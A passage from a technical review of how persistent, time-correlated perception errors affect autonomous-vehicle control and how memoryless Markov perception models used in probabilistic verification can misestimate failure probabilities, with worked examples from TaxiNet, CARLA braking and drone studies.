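The car responds to roughly the last second of errors, so independent errors to the left and right largely cancel. An error that lasts for a second or more doesn't cancel, and the car drifts towards the estimated centre. If s is 20 cm, the spread of the car's position grows from about 5 cm to 14 cm at r = 0.9. This threefold increase raises the failure probability 12,000-fold because the tails of a Gaussian distribution fall off so steeply. The 12,000-fold figure depends on the Gaussian assumption, but the spreads don't.

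The problem would not show up in the car's own records. The offset that the controller receives, x + e, has a spread of 1.03s with independent errors, 0.74s at r = 0.9 and 0.31s at r = 0.99. As the errors vary more slowly, the car appears better centred but actually strays further from the centre. An engineer needs an outside reference, such as a surveyed track, to detect this.

For the same reason, a noise tolerance measured in a test applies only to noise with the same correlation over time. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports that a simulated car kept its lane at perception noise levels of up to 1.8% on one track and 2.0% on another, and deviated on curves at higher levels. In the example loop, noise with r = 0.9 moves the car as far as independent noise about three times as large. If that ratio held for the simulated car,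 a 2% tolerance for independent noise would shrink to about 0.65% for noise with r = 0.9.

### Speeds calculated from positions

Independence is pessimistic for a calculation that takes differences. Suppose a car estimates how fast it is closing on the vehicle ahead by subtracting successive position estimates and dividing by the time between them. The error in the difference is e(t) − e(t−1), which has variance

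2s²(1 − r).

When a controller calculates speed from the difference between two successive distance estimates, the error in that difference has variance 2s²(1 − r), where s² is the variance of each estimate's error and r is the correlation between the two errors. At r = 0.9 this is 0.2s², whereas assuming independence gives 2s², ten times as much. For example, if two successive estimates are both 20 cm too long, the errors cancel and the calculated speed is exactly right.

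With s = 20 cm and 10 frames a second, the speed error has a standard deviation of 2.8 metres per second if the errors are independent and 0.9 if r = 0.9. The probability that the speed is wrong by more than 2 metres per second is 48% with independent errors and 2.5% with correlated ones. An engineer who assumed independence would overestimate the rate of false emergency braking from such errors by a factor of about 19, and by more for larger thresholds.

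In the steering loop, the correction in each frame is g times the received offset, which gets smaller as r rises. Assuming independence therefore overstates how much the car steers, and so how uncomfortable the ride is, but understates how far the car strays.

Some estimators use this cancellation deliberately. *Towards Consistent Batch State Estimation Using a Time-Correlated Measurement Noise Model* (Yoon and Barfoot, 2023) describes older methods that combine successive measurements so that the correlated part of the noise cancels. For the autoregressive error, subtracting r times the previous error leaves only the fresh part, which has variance (1 − r²)s², or 0.19s² at r = 0.9.

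### Slow errors, fast errors and the loop's response

Both cases follow from one rule. Any sequence of errors can be broken down into oscillations, from very slow ones to ones that change sign every frame. The spectrum is the amount of variance at each frequency. Independent errors have a flat spectrum, with equal amounts everywhere. The autoregressive error's spectrum, which García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel (2020), in *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure*, also use, is

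S(ω) = s²(1 − r²)/(1 + r² − 2r cos ω),

leaving out a factor for the time step. Here ω is how far the oscillation advances per frame, from 0 for a constant error to π for one that alternates. At r = 0.9 the spectrum is 19 times the flat level at ω = 0 and one nineteenth of it at ω = π.

A linear loop multiplies the variance at each frequency by a fixed factor, called its squared frequency response. For the steering loop this is

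g²/(1 + f² − 2f cos ω).

A constant error passes through in full. An error that oscillates with a period of six seconds passes on half its variance, one with a period of one second about 3%, and one that alternates every frame 1/361. The variance of the car's offset is the average, over all frequencies, of the fraction passed on times the error's spectrum.

Assuming independence replaces the true error spectrum with a flat one of the same total power. The resulting estimate is too low if the real errors are concentrated at frequencies the loop passes, and too high if at frequencies it suppresses. Persistent errors are mostly low-frequency, so loops that average out noise remove less of them than they would of independent errors. Taking the difference between successive positions multiplies the error spectrum by 2 − 2 cos ω, which is 0 for constant errors and 4 for alternating ones, so it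 amplifies high-frequency errors most.

Many calculations both average and subtract measurements. Suppose the car smooths its speed estimate by subtracting its average measured position over the previous five frames from the average over the latest five. The error variance of the difference is 0.40s² for independent errors, 0.80s² at r = 0.7, 0.50s² at r = 0.9 and 0.07s² at r = 0.99. Assuming independence therefore gives half the true variance at r = 0.7 and about six times the true variance at r = 0.99. As with bursts of missed frames, the worst errors last about as long as the system's time window.

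So an engineer who doesn't know r can't simply assume the longest plausible correlation. García Crespillo and colleagues make this point about navigation filters, where the spectra for different correlation times cross. They use a proof that if a model's spectrum lies above the true one at every frequency, the error variance computed from the model is an upper bound on the true error variance for any linear estimator. For an error whose correlation time (the time over which the correlation falls to about 37%) lies between τ_min and τ_max, they derive the tightest bounding model of the same autoregressive type. Its correlation time is √(τ_min τ_max), and its variance is s²√(τ_max/τ_min).

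The steering loop is also a linear filter of the errors, so the bound applies to it. For correlation times between 1 and 10 seconds, the bounding model has a correlation time of 3.2 seconds and 3.2 times the variance. It bounds the variance of the car's offset at 2.4s², compared with a worst true value of 0.91s², and the variance of the position difference at 0.197s², compared with 0.190s². Both bounds are safe, though the first is much looser. Assuming a correlation time of 10 seconds would give the correct worst case for the offset but only 0.02s² for the difference, about a tenth of the worst true value.

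Models that generate artificial errors differ in whether they include this persistence. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes neural networks that learn from recorded drives to produce time series of position and speed errors. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues use a Markov chain to make missed detections persist, but they draw errors in distance and angle independently in each frame, around an average that depends on the zone around the car and the level of visibility. In a simulation built this way, a controller that averages positions would probably perform better than it would on the road, and one that subtracts positions would probably perform worse.

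### Filters that are too sure of themselves

Most vehicles have a filter between perception and control that combines many measurements and calculates how uncertain the result is. If the filter treats the errors as independent, it underestimates that uncertainty. The average of 100 independent measurements has a spread of 0.1s. At r = 0.9 the spread is 0.41s, so the 100 frames give about the same precision as six independent ones.

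Yoon and Barfoot measured the effect on a robot that located itself with a laser rangefinder, using about 12,000 time steps of 0.1 seconds and a motion-capture system for the true position. They divided the squared error of the estimate by the uncertainty that the estimator calculated. This ratio should average 3, one for each of the two position coordinates and one for the heading. It averaged 13.5 for an estimator that assumed errors were independent over time, and 3.91 for one that let each error depend on the five before it.

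The estimates themselves improved much less, with the typical position error falling from 2.21 to 2.05 cm. A controller with a safety margin proportional to the calculated uncertainty would still have kept less than half the margin it should have.

### How often the car leaves its lane

The spread of the offset gives the chance that the car is outside the lane at a given moment. The chance that it leaves the lane at some point during a trajectory also depends on how long each excursion lasts. A car that is outside the lane 1% of the time may leave often and briefly, or rarely and for longer.

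Take the edge of the safe region to be a distance s on either side of the centre. The rate at which excursions begin follows from the joint Gaussian distribution of the car's offsets in two neighbouring frames:

| | Independent errors | r = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of time outside | 0.000013 | 0.16 |
| An excursion begins on average every | 110,000 frames (3 hours) | 81 frames (8 seconds) |
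| Average length of an excursion | 1.4 frames | 13 frames |

With persistent errors, the share of time spent outside the lane is 12,000 times higher, but excursions begin only about 1,300 times as often, because each lasts nine times as long. The ratio of time shares would therefore overstate how much persistence increases the number of lane departures.

To separate this effect from that of the spread, suppose an engineer sets the edge separately for each loop so that the car is outside exactly 1% of the time in both. With independent errors, the car then leaves every 20 seconds on average and stays out for two frames. At r = 0.9, it leaves every 83 seconds on average and stays out for eight frames. A trajectory of 100 frames has an average of 0.50 excursions with independent errors and 0.13 at r = 0.9. The chance of at least one excursion is somewhat lower in both cases because excursions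 tend to cluster.

If any departure means a crash, persistent errors are about four times safer here, even though the two loops look identical at any single moment. In the fixed lane, persistent errors are far more dangerous because they also widen the spread.

### What the stability proofs establish

Control theorists more often ask whether the offset stays bounded. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and a companion paper, *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025), treat missed detections and errors of size together. A Markov chain switches between a mode in which the car detects the vehicle ahead and one in which it misses it. In their car-following examples, the car loses the distance measurement in the missed mode but keeps an estimate of relative speed. Gaussian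 noise, drawn independently over time, disturbs the measurements in both modes. Yan and colleagues also add a slow bias and assume only that it is bounded.

Their main theorem gives a sufficient condition for the average squared deviation to stay bounded. Let A_i be the matrix that carries the deviation from one frame to the next in mode i, and p_ij the probability of switching from mode i to mode j. The system is stable in this sense if there are positive definite matrices P_i such that, for every mode i,

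Σ_j p_ij A_iᵀ P_j A_i − P_i < 0.

Each P_i weights the squared deviation in mode i. The inequality requires this weighted square to shrink on average in the next frame, whatever the current mode and deviation. The companion paper proves the continuous-time equivalent.

Noise and bias don't appear in the condition and only affect how large the deviation is once the loop has settled. This agrees with the steering loop, where even the slowest errors can't push the spread above s. Missed detections appear in the condition, through p_ij, because they change how the loop behaves.

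A one-dimensional example shows how much the persistence of errors can matter. A balancing robot's deviation from its target shrinks by a factor of 0.9 after a correct frame and grows by a factor of 1.5 after a wrong one, which gives it no usable estimate. 5% of frames are wrong. If errors are independent, the average squared deviation changes each frame by a factor of 0.95 × 0.81 + 0.05 × 2.25 ≈ 0.88, so the robot is stable. With a persistence of 0.8, a wrong frame is followed by another with probability 0.8, and each further wrong frame multiplies the squared deviation by 2.25. Because 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8 is greater than 1, the average squared deviation grows without limit.

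The largest growth per wrong frame the robot can withstand is 2.15 with independent errors and 1.11 with persistent ones. In the unstable case, almost every trajectory would still return to the target if there were no noise, but rare long bursts of wrong frames make the average diverge.

Yan and colleagues tested their controllers in simulations where 40% of frames were misses and a miss continued with probability 0.7. Because their time step was only 0.01 seconds, the average miss lasted about a thirtieth of a second. In the companion paper's tests, the average miss lasted a quarter of a second. The share of time spent in misses rose from 11% to 43% because misses became more frequent, so these tests don't isolate the effect of longer misses. At the high miss rates in both papers, the intelligent driver model, a standard car-following rule, failed to settle and led to collisions or near-collisions,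 while controllers designed with the theorems stayed stable.

The companion paper also derives a bound on the average squared deviation that holds at all times, and recommends it for tasks in which the system must stay inside a prescribed region. That claim is too strong, because an average squared deviation of M guarantees only that the chance of being further than c from the target at a given moment is at most M/c². In the steering loop with r = 0.9 and a lane edge at 3s, this limit is 5.6%, while the actual chance is about 0.002%. Summed over 100 frames, the limit exceeds 1, so it gives no useful bound on the chance of leaving the lane during those frames. With Gaussian noise that never stops, even a stable loop will eventually leave any fixed region.

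The theorems also require the engineer to know the switching probabilities and the size of the noise in advance. The companion paper lists this as a limitation, since both may vary with weather, traffic and lighting.

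## Formal verification with memoryless perception models

Formal verification analyzes everything a mathematical model of a system can do, whereas testing only samples what the system does. When perception makes random errors, the usual tool is a probabilistic model checker, which takes a Markov model and an event such as "the aircraft leaves the taxiway" and computes the event's probability. The answer is exact for the model, but whether it holds for the aircraft depends on how the model represents the camera and the neural network. Most studies use a memoryless perception model, which omits the switching probabilities that represent persistence in the theorems of Yan and colleagues.

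### From 11,108 images to a Markov chain

TaxiNet, Boeing's neural network for taxiing aircraft, has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, which is far too much detail for a Markov chain. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replace the camera and the network with a table of how often the network is wrong.

The aircraft's true state is one of 15 combinations of five bins for sideways distance from the centre line (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and three for heading (left, straight and right). The confusion matrix comes from running the network on 11,108 labelled images and counting its outputs. The aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 of the images, and the network classified 4,748 of these as straight, 2,139 as left and 148 as right. Dividing by 7,035 gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021, which form one row of the matrix.

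The controller and the aircraft follow fixed rules. For example, if the estimate is "on the centre line, heading left", the controller turns right. If an aircraft on the centre line is heading straight and turns right, it moves into the bin to the right and ends up heading right.

In the combined model, the probability of moving from one true state to another is the sum of the probabilities of all the network's estimates that would lead the controller to issue a command taking the aircraft from the first state to the second. Badithela and colleagues give the same procedure as a short algorithm for their car and pedestrian example. An aircraft pointing straight along the centre line has a probability of 0.614 of staying there in the next frame, 0.121 of drifting left and 0.266 of drifting right.

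The model checker PRISM can then work backwards from the failures. An unsafe state has failure probability 1. With one frame left, the failure probability of any other state is its total probability of moving to an unsafe state. With two frames left, PRISM multiplies the probability of moving to each possible next state by that state's one-frame failure probability, then adds the products. It repeats this calculation for each additional frame. For a horizon of 30 steps, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

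### What the taxiing model predicts

Boeing's two safety requirements are that the aircraft stay within 8 metres of the centre line and that its heading stay within 35 degrees of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues plot the failure probabilities, but they also print the model's code, so readers can calculate the values themselves.

The most likely quick failure requires two perception errors. The aircraft points straight along the centre line, but the network reports "heading left", as it did for 30% of such images. The controller turns right, leaving the aircraft right of centre and pointing right. If the network again reports "heading left", as it did for 10.7% of right-pointing images, and places the aircraft on the centre line, the controller turns further right and the heading passes 35 degrees. Including a few rarer combinations, the probability of failing this way within two frames is 0.266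 × 0.037, or about 1%. The probability of either kind of failure is 2.6% after three frames and about 47% after 29 frames (a horizon of 30, since the counter starts at 1). TaxiNet is an experimental network that put the heading in the wrong bin in 30% of the images, so these figures don't indicate how a finished product would perform.

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that images are independent draws from a fixed distribution. To keep the model simple, they also treat the errors in position and heading as independent of each other, although both estimates come from the same image.

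To account for the limited number of images, they used a second tool, FACT, to put confidence intervals around the failure probabilities, though it could not get beyond a horizon of 4 within two hours. These intervals cover the possibility that 0.304 should be 0.31, but not that the network is more likely to report "heading left" again after reporting it once.

### A guard that takes another picture

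Păsăreanu and colleagues also add a run-time guard that checks each image before the controller uses it. They used 5,554 other images to look for patterns in the network's internal values that went with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One pattern fitted 755 images, and the network was wrong on all of them. The guard rejects any image that fits one of the selected patterns. It rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 test images (17.9%). On the rest, the network's accuracy was 76% for heading, up from 70% without the guard, and 66% for position, up from 62%.

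When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard reduces the probability of failure within three frames from 2.6% to 1.2%. In the model, each new image independently fails the check with probability 0.179, so the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179^10, or about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues take this low probability of aborting as a sign that the mechanism works well.

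That figure depends almost entirely on assuming independence. If the ten images are nearly identical, the guard will either accept the first or reject them all, so the probability of aborting is 17.9%, about five million times that figure. In intermediate cases, where each rejection is followed by another with probability a, as in the two-state error chain, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179 × a^9. This is 1 in 2,900 for a = 0.5 and 1 in 14 for a = 0.9.

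The value is probably high, because in the model no time passes between readings and the aircraft doesn't move until an image passes the check. Images taken that quickly from the same spot would differ only by sensor noise. If the system spread the readings out to get different images, the aircraft would keep rolling without a new command, and the model would have to include that motion.

The rejection rate also depends on the aircraft's state, which the guard model does not include. The guard rejected 5% of images where the aircraft pointed left and 21% of those where it pointed straight. Using the 21% rate alone makes ten rejections in a row about six times as likely, but this effect is small compared with that of similar images.

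Aborting is meant to be safe, so this error mostly affects the estimate of how often the system aborts. But similarity between consecutive images can also affect the failure probability. An image that the guard accepts after four rejections probably resembles the rejected ones, and the network is probably less accurate on it than on a typical accepted image, but the model uses the same accuracy for both.

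### What averaging over lasting conditions hides

Suppose that 5% of trajectories take place in a condition that makes the obstacle hard to see, such as low sun. The detector misses the obstacle in 80% of frames on these trajectories and in 1% of frames on the others, and errors are independent within each trajectory. A tester who pools all the frames measures a miss rate of 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0495, which is the correct entry for the confusion matrix.

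Over ten frames, the detector misses every frame of a hard trajectory with probability 0.8^10 = 0.107. Hard trajectories make up 5% of the total, so the overall probability of ten misses is about 0.005. Assuming independent misses at the average rate gives 0.0495^10, or about 10^-13. If a single miss is enough to cause failure, the same assumption gives a failure probability of 0.40, while the true probability is 0.14 because most trajectories have few misses.

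| Ten frames | All missed | At least one missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True probability | 0.005 | 0.14 |
| From the average rate | 10^-13 | 0.40 |
| From a two-state chain with the same p and a | 0.001 | 0.20 |

The last row uses a persistence of 0.65, the value a tester would measure from pairs of consecutive frames. The two-state chain removes most of the error, but its estimate for ten misses is still too low by a factor of five because every burst in the chain ends at the same rate.

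The same thing can happen in the taxiing model. The network reported "heading left" for 10.7% of the images in which the aircraft pointed right. Suppose these errors all came from one lasting cause, such as a long shadow beside the taxiway, that is present on 10.7% of trajectories and makes the network report "heading left" in every frame. Every entry in the published matrix would still be correct if the error rates on the other trajectories brought the averages back to its values.

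The probability of failure is now about 10% within three frames, compared with 2.6% in the memoryless model, and about 24% within 29 frames, compared with 47%. The memoryless model underestimates the probability by a factor of nearly four on a short trajectory and overestimates it by a factor of two on a long one. Nearly all the aircraft with the shadow fail within a few frames, but each can fail only once, and the others make fewer errors than the average rates imply.

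Design decisions can depend on the same assumption. Badithela and colleagues found that a car starting at speed 1 stops for the pedestrian equally often whether its top speed is 3 or 10. They explain that the car speeds up only if the classifier repeatedly reports an empty pavement, and that several such errors in a row are improbable. With a pedestrian present, their matrix gives "empty" a probability of 3/15, so if errors are independent, the nine in a row needed to reach speed 10 have a probability of about 1 in 2 million. If the classifier tends to repeat its errors, the car will reach high speeds much more often. It needs 55 road cells to stop from speed 10 but only 6 from speed 3, so the top speed would then affect how often it stops for the pedestrian.

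### When states can share an entry

A memoryless model merges situations that differ in ways the matrix doesn't record. Kemeny and Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) gives the condition under which such merging is harmless. If the states of a detailed Markov chain are sorted into groups and only the current group is tracked, the resulting process is a Markov chain from every starting point only if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each other group. A chain that meets this condition is called *lumpable*.

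In the example of the hard-to-see obstacle, the detailed chain has a state for each combination of distance and condition, and the memoryless model groups these states by distance. At 30 metres, a car in the hard condition misses the obstacle with probability 0.8 and any other car with probability 0.01, so the chain isn't lumpable. The average miss probability of 0.0495 is correct only while 5% of the cars are in the hard condition. That share rises to 81% among cars that have just missed the obstacle once and to 99.7% among those that have missed it twice in a row, for which the probability of a third miss is almost 0.8.

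In principle, an engineer could keep the small model and change its transition probabilities. The probability of being in state y in the next frame is the sum, over all states x, of the probability of being in x now times the probability of moving from x to y. This holds even for processes with memory, as long as the probability of moving from x to y is calculated among the trajectories that are in x at that frame. A Markov chain with these transition probabilities would give exactly the right failure probability, provided that it keeps failed trajectories in an unsafe state, as the taxiing model does.

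The rates in a confusion matrix differ from those the calculation needs because they come from a fixed set of test images. Most cars that are still at full speed 20 metres from the obstacle are in the hard condition, since a car that had seen the obstacle would have slowed down. The calculation therefore needs a rate close to 0.8, but the matrix has 0.0495. To measure the right rate, the tester would have to collect closed-loop trajectories that reach this state. These are rare, and the matrix was used to avoid having to collect them.

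### Trackers and filters

The vehicle's own software can also introduce memory. The output of a tracker or filter depends on previous frames even if the detector's errors are independent. For example, if a filter averages the last ten measurements, successive estimates share nine of them, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9.

Cleaveland, Sokolsky and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, start from a system whose estimator carries an internal state from frame to frame. To build a model that a checker can analyse, they simulate the system, record the differences between the true and the estimated state, and sort them into a table of probabilities. The model then draws an error from this table in every frame, so it leaves out the estimator's memory. The models still gave conservative results in a case study of simulated water tanks, possibly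 in part because the paper represents the rest of the system by its worst case within each bin, which adds a safety margin.

Software memory is easier to add to a model than a lasting condition, because engineers know what the software stores. A tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses needs a counter with ten values, which makes the model about ten times larger. Păsăreanu and colleagues include such a counter for their guard's rejections. Adding the counter leaves the rejections independent of each other, so the model also has to include the lasting condition.

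### Emergency braking in a simulator

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) aim to build memoryless models that reliably avoid underestimating the probability of failure. Their system is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and has to stop at least 5 metres short of it. When the detector reports the obstacle, the controller chooses no, light or full braking, depending on speed and distance. The system has no tracker, and the car doesn't brake in any frame where the detector misses the obstacle.

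The method has three steps:

1. Divide the range of distances into bins.
2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the detection rate instead of a single value. To be 95% sure that all the intervals are right at once, share the 5% chance of error among the bins, so that with 40 bins each interval has a confidence level of 99.875%.
3. Widen each interval, because the detector does better at the near edge of a bin than at the far edge. To estimate the difference, fit a smooth curve (a logistic regression) to the detection rate over the whole range of distances, and add the curve's change across the bin to both ends of the interval.

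The result is an interval Markov decision process, a Markov model whose transition probabilities are known only to lie within intervals. PRISM calculates its best-case and worst-case probabilities of safety.

Cleaveland and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the object detector YOLO11 and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To measure detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 metres per second from about 210 metres away, which gave 181,000 frames. To estimate the crash probability, they let the braking system drive 500 times from 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. It crashed 330 times, which puts the true probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence.

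Models with single values in place of intervals still produce a range of probabilities, because a car somewhere within a bin can move to more than one next bin, but that range never contained the true probability at any bin width. With intervals but no widening step, the range contained it only when the bins were small. The full method's range contained it at every bin width.

The method's proof requires successive frames to be independent given the car's state. For a car in state x, it assumes a detection probability that depends only on x, derives the distribution of the next state, and repeats this step at every frame. The sensing noise is a separate variable in each frame, and the paper doesn't discuss whether it may persist across frames. If some obstacles are hard to see throughout an approach, the step is invalid, and more data only narrows the interval around the average detection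 rate. The proof also assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that the fitted curve captures how much the detection probability changes within a bin.

The experiment doesn't vary how long errors last, so it can't show how much persistence matters in practice. A second experiment, with a synthetic detector, shows that single-value models can fail without any persistence. The detector's errors are independent from frame to frame given the distance, and its probability of detection rises from 0.18 at 50 metres to 0.95 at 5 metres. The single-value models still missed the true probability when the bins were moderate or large. In CARLA they failed with small bins as well. Persistent misses could explain that, but so could the difference in speed, since Cleaveland and colleagues measured the detection rates at 6 metres per second and counted crashes at 20.

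The full method's success is ambiguous for the same reason, because a wide enough interval will contain the true value whatever the source of the errors. Cleaveland and colleagues describe the intervals in the synthetic experiment as quite conservative for wide bins. The system also crashed in two-thirds of the trials, so the experiment provides little evidence about crash probabilities of one in a million, where assuming independence can distort the estimates most.

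### How much the state explains

Modellers can reply that conditioning on the true state removes much of the dependence between frames, because the state accounts for much of the error. TaxiNet's heading estimate was wrong for 4% of images when the aircraft pointed left and 48% when it pointed right, so a memoryless model that conditions on heading correctly produces clusters of errors while the aircraft points right.

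*Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* measures how well a vehicle detector's misses can be predicted from the scene. Innes and Ramamoorthy took 37,498 labelled obstacles from KITTI, a public set of traffic images, and trained a small network to predict which of them the detector would find. The network used 14 variables covering each vehicle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it was hidden. They scored its predictions by cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the outcomes are given the predictions, so lower is better. Predicting the average detection rate for every obstacle scored 0.260, and using the 14 variables cut this by 13%, to 0.226. The same calculation for TaxiNet's heading errors, with the true heading as the only variable, gives a reduction of 9%.

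So the state matters, but whether the network fails on a particular image depends mostly on other factors. A memoryless model handles these correctly if they are noise that changes with every frame, but badly if they are paint, weather and lighting, which persist from frame to frame. Single labelled images can't distinguish the two cases. Innes and Ramamoorthy concede that their variables probably don't explain all the variation, and name time of day, weather and road reflections as missing.

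They then used the trained network as a memoryless perception model in CARLA, with a car following another at 70 km/h until the car in front brakes. In 10,000 ordinary simulations there were no crashes. To reach rarer events, they used importance sampling, lowering the detection rate at the distances where a miss is dangerous and correcting for this by weighting each trajectory by how likely it was under the original rates. This gave a crash probability of about 5 × 10^-15. If one car in a million had a shape or colour that the detector never recognised, the crash probability would be at least about one in a million, 200 million times the estimate. A sample of 37,498 obstacles is too small to rule this out.

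Innes and Ramamoorthy's introduction includes a simpler calculation that shows how such numbers arise. If a detector is right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a failure requires missing an obstacle for a full second at 20 images a second, the probability of failure is 0.01^20, or 10^-40. They use this figure to show why ordinary simulation is impractical for rare events. It also implies that practically no car would ever crash this way, which is hard to believe of any real detector.

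### Why engineers use them anyway

Memoryless models are small, and their size doesn't depend on the network's number of parameters or the complexity of the images. The obstacle to adding persistence is data rather than computing power. A lasting condition with two values would only double the taxiing model from 15 true states to 30, but the images would need a label for the condition, which ordinary confusion matrices don't have.

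The models are also easier to audit than most simulations of a complete driving system. Each probability in the taxiing model is one count of images divided by another. A reviewer can see from the matrix that the network recognised the far-left position in only 101 of 398 images, and that it never mistook far left for right or far right for left. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that developers use such observations to decide where to collect more training images. Since they published the full code, a critic can change an assumption and recalculate the result, as with the shadow beside the taxiway.

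Some comparisons are useful even if the probabilities are wrong. Badithela and colleagues varied how readily the classifier reports a pedestrian. A more sensitive classifier made the car stop more reliably for pedestrians but also more often when there were none, so no single setting was best for all the requirements. That trade-off would probably remain if errors persisted over time, although the size of each effect would change.

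Memoryless models can also guide training. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) use one to calculate how dangerous each possible error is in each state, then penalise the dangerous errors more heavily when they train the network. In one example, a motor has to keep a pendulum upright using estimates from camera images. If the pendulum leans to one side, overestimating the lean still produces a push in the right direction, while an estimate of "upright" produces no push. With the new penalties, the pendulum stayed up for an average of 492 frames out of 500, compared with 234 without them. In a simulated collision-avoidance system for aircraft, the method reduced collision risk by up to 37%.

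The pendulum figures come from closed-loop trials with the trained network itself, so they would reflect any persistent errors in its output. If the memoryless model is wrong here, the training is less effective than it could be, but the reported safety figure is still a measurement. Corso and colleagues also include a setting that makes the risk calculation more cautious. At its extreme, the calculation considers only the worst possible sequence of errors, however improbable, so the independence assumption no longer matters.

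## Simulations that vary how long errors last

In a simulator, the experimenter knows the true position of every car and pedestrian and can choose what the driving software receives. They can therefore set how long errors last separately from how often they occur, and then count the collisions. Such experiments measure how a particular controller reacts to artificial errors, but they provide little evidence about how long real errors last.

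### Hiding the vehicle ahead

In 2020 experiments, Piazzoni and colleagues connected a driving simulator to Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They bypassed Apollo's perception and sent its planner the true list of objects, with one change. A two-state error chain removed the vehicle ahead from the list for a while and then restored it. The simulated car approached a vehicle that averaged 7, 10 or 15 metres per second and followed it to a red light. The share of time in which the vehicle was visible ranged from 0 to 100%, and the average time before the chain switched states was up to ten seconds. Each experiment had at least 30 trials.

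The share of trials without a collision rose with the share of time the vehicle was visible, but only up to about 75%, after which it stayed flat. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough.

The flat part is a little odd because, in the two-state chain with the average gap held constant, failures should keep falling roughly in proportion to the share of missed frames. Going from 25% missed to 5% should remove about four-fifths of them. Either there were almost no failures left to remove, or something other than missed detections caused the rest. The second is a real possibility with this software, because in another of their tests, with a pedestrian standing in the road, the car failed even when perception was perfect.

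The finding about gap length is limited because the experimenters plotted success against the longest gap that occurred in each trial. If a car crashes whenever it is blind for k frames in a row, the longest gap alone determines the outcome, and a trial with a longer gap can never be safer. The plot therefore can't show the peak that the two-state chain predicts, because that peak depends on longer bursts being rarer.

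The earlier worked case (5% of frames wrong, 100 frames, a tolerated gap of five) shows how both results can hold. With bursts averaging five frames, 67% of trajectories contain a miss and about half of those fail, for an overall failure probability of 0.35. With bursts averaging 100 frames, only 10% of trajectories contain a miss, but about 95% of those fail, for an overall failure probability of 0.09. Long bursts look far more dangerous when trajectories are sorted by their longest gap, even though they cause fewer failures overall.

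### Gaps learned from recorded drives

Piazzoni and colleagues estimated the settings of their 2023 model from data instead of choosing them by hand as before. They replayed nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded scenes of 20 seconds each, through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the human annotations. They divided the space around the car into 30-degree sectors, cut each sector into zones 10 metres deep, and fitted a separate two-state chain to each combination of zone and one of four visibility levels. A miss is therefore more likely to continue in some zones than in others, and more likely to continue when the object is half hidden. Some combinations had little or no data, so the fitting procedure pulled their values towards those of neighbouring zones.

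The annotations come twice a second, so a miss that lasts 0.2 seconds usually falls between two of them. The fitted chain can't be used to distinguish a gap of 0.1 seconds from one of 0.4 seconds, and differences in that range determine whether the example car crashes. The chain's transition probabilities are also specific to half-second steps. If 80% of misses continue to the next annotation, the average gap is 2.5 seconds. Applying the same 80% ten times a second would shorten the average to half a second, so anyone who reuses such a matrix at another frame rate has to convert it.

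They simulated three sets of sensors in three situations, with 500 trials of each pair:

| Came within 1 metre of the obstacle | Camera only | Laser scanner only | Camera, laser scanner and radar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

Zero failures in 500 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The pedestrian scenario was less dangerous when a slower vehicle was also on the road, which the paper attributes to the car driving more slowly.

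These trials give weaker evidence about persistence than the hand-made ones, because changing the sensors changes the detection rate, the length of the gaps and the position errors all at once, and there was no comparison in which misses had the same rates but no memory. Piazzoni and colleagues acknowledge that the model also leaves out phantom objects and that a proper validation would need physical tests.

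The two papers disagree on how much position error affects safety. In the 2020 paper, adding noise to a jaywalking pedestrian's position, up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees of angle, made little difference. In the 2023 paper, position error made the camera-only car fail almost every time. The 2020 noise averaged zero and was independent in each frame, so a planner that combines several frames could cancel much of it. The 2023 model adds an average error in each zone that doesn't cancel. That may explain the disagreement, although the papers also differed in the size of the errors and the version of Apollo.

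### A drone that flies on old estimates

Samal, Walton and colleagues (2023) compared persistent and independent misses in *A Markovian Error Model for False Negatives in DNN-based Perception-Driven Control Systems*. They argue that persistent misses in effect lower the rate at which the controller gets new information. In a drone simulator, their Markov model estimated control performance better than a model with independent errors.

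The lower rate is temporary. If 5% of frames are wrong in both models, the drone receives the same number of correct estimates over a long flight. But at ten frames a second, a burst of five wrong frames makes the drone wait 0.6 seconds between correct estimates, as if its camera had slowed to 1.7 frames a second. With independent errors, the wait is hardly ever longer than 0.2 seconds.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that wind pushes the drone off course at a constant speed whenever it has no current estimate, and that the next correct one puts it right. The drift at any moment is then proportional to the number of wrong frames since the last correct one. In the two-state chain, the average of its square is

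p(1 + a)/(1 − a)²,

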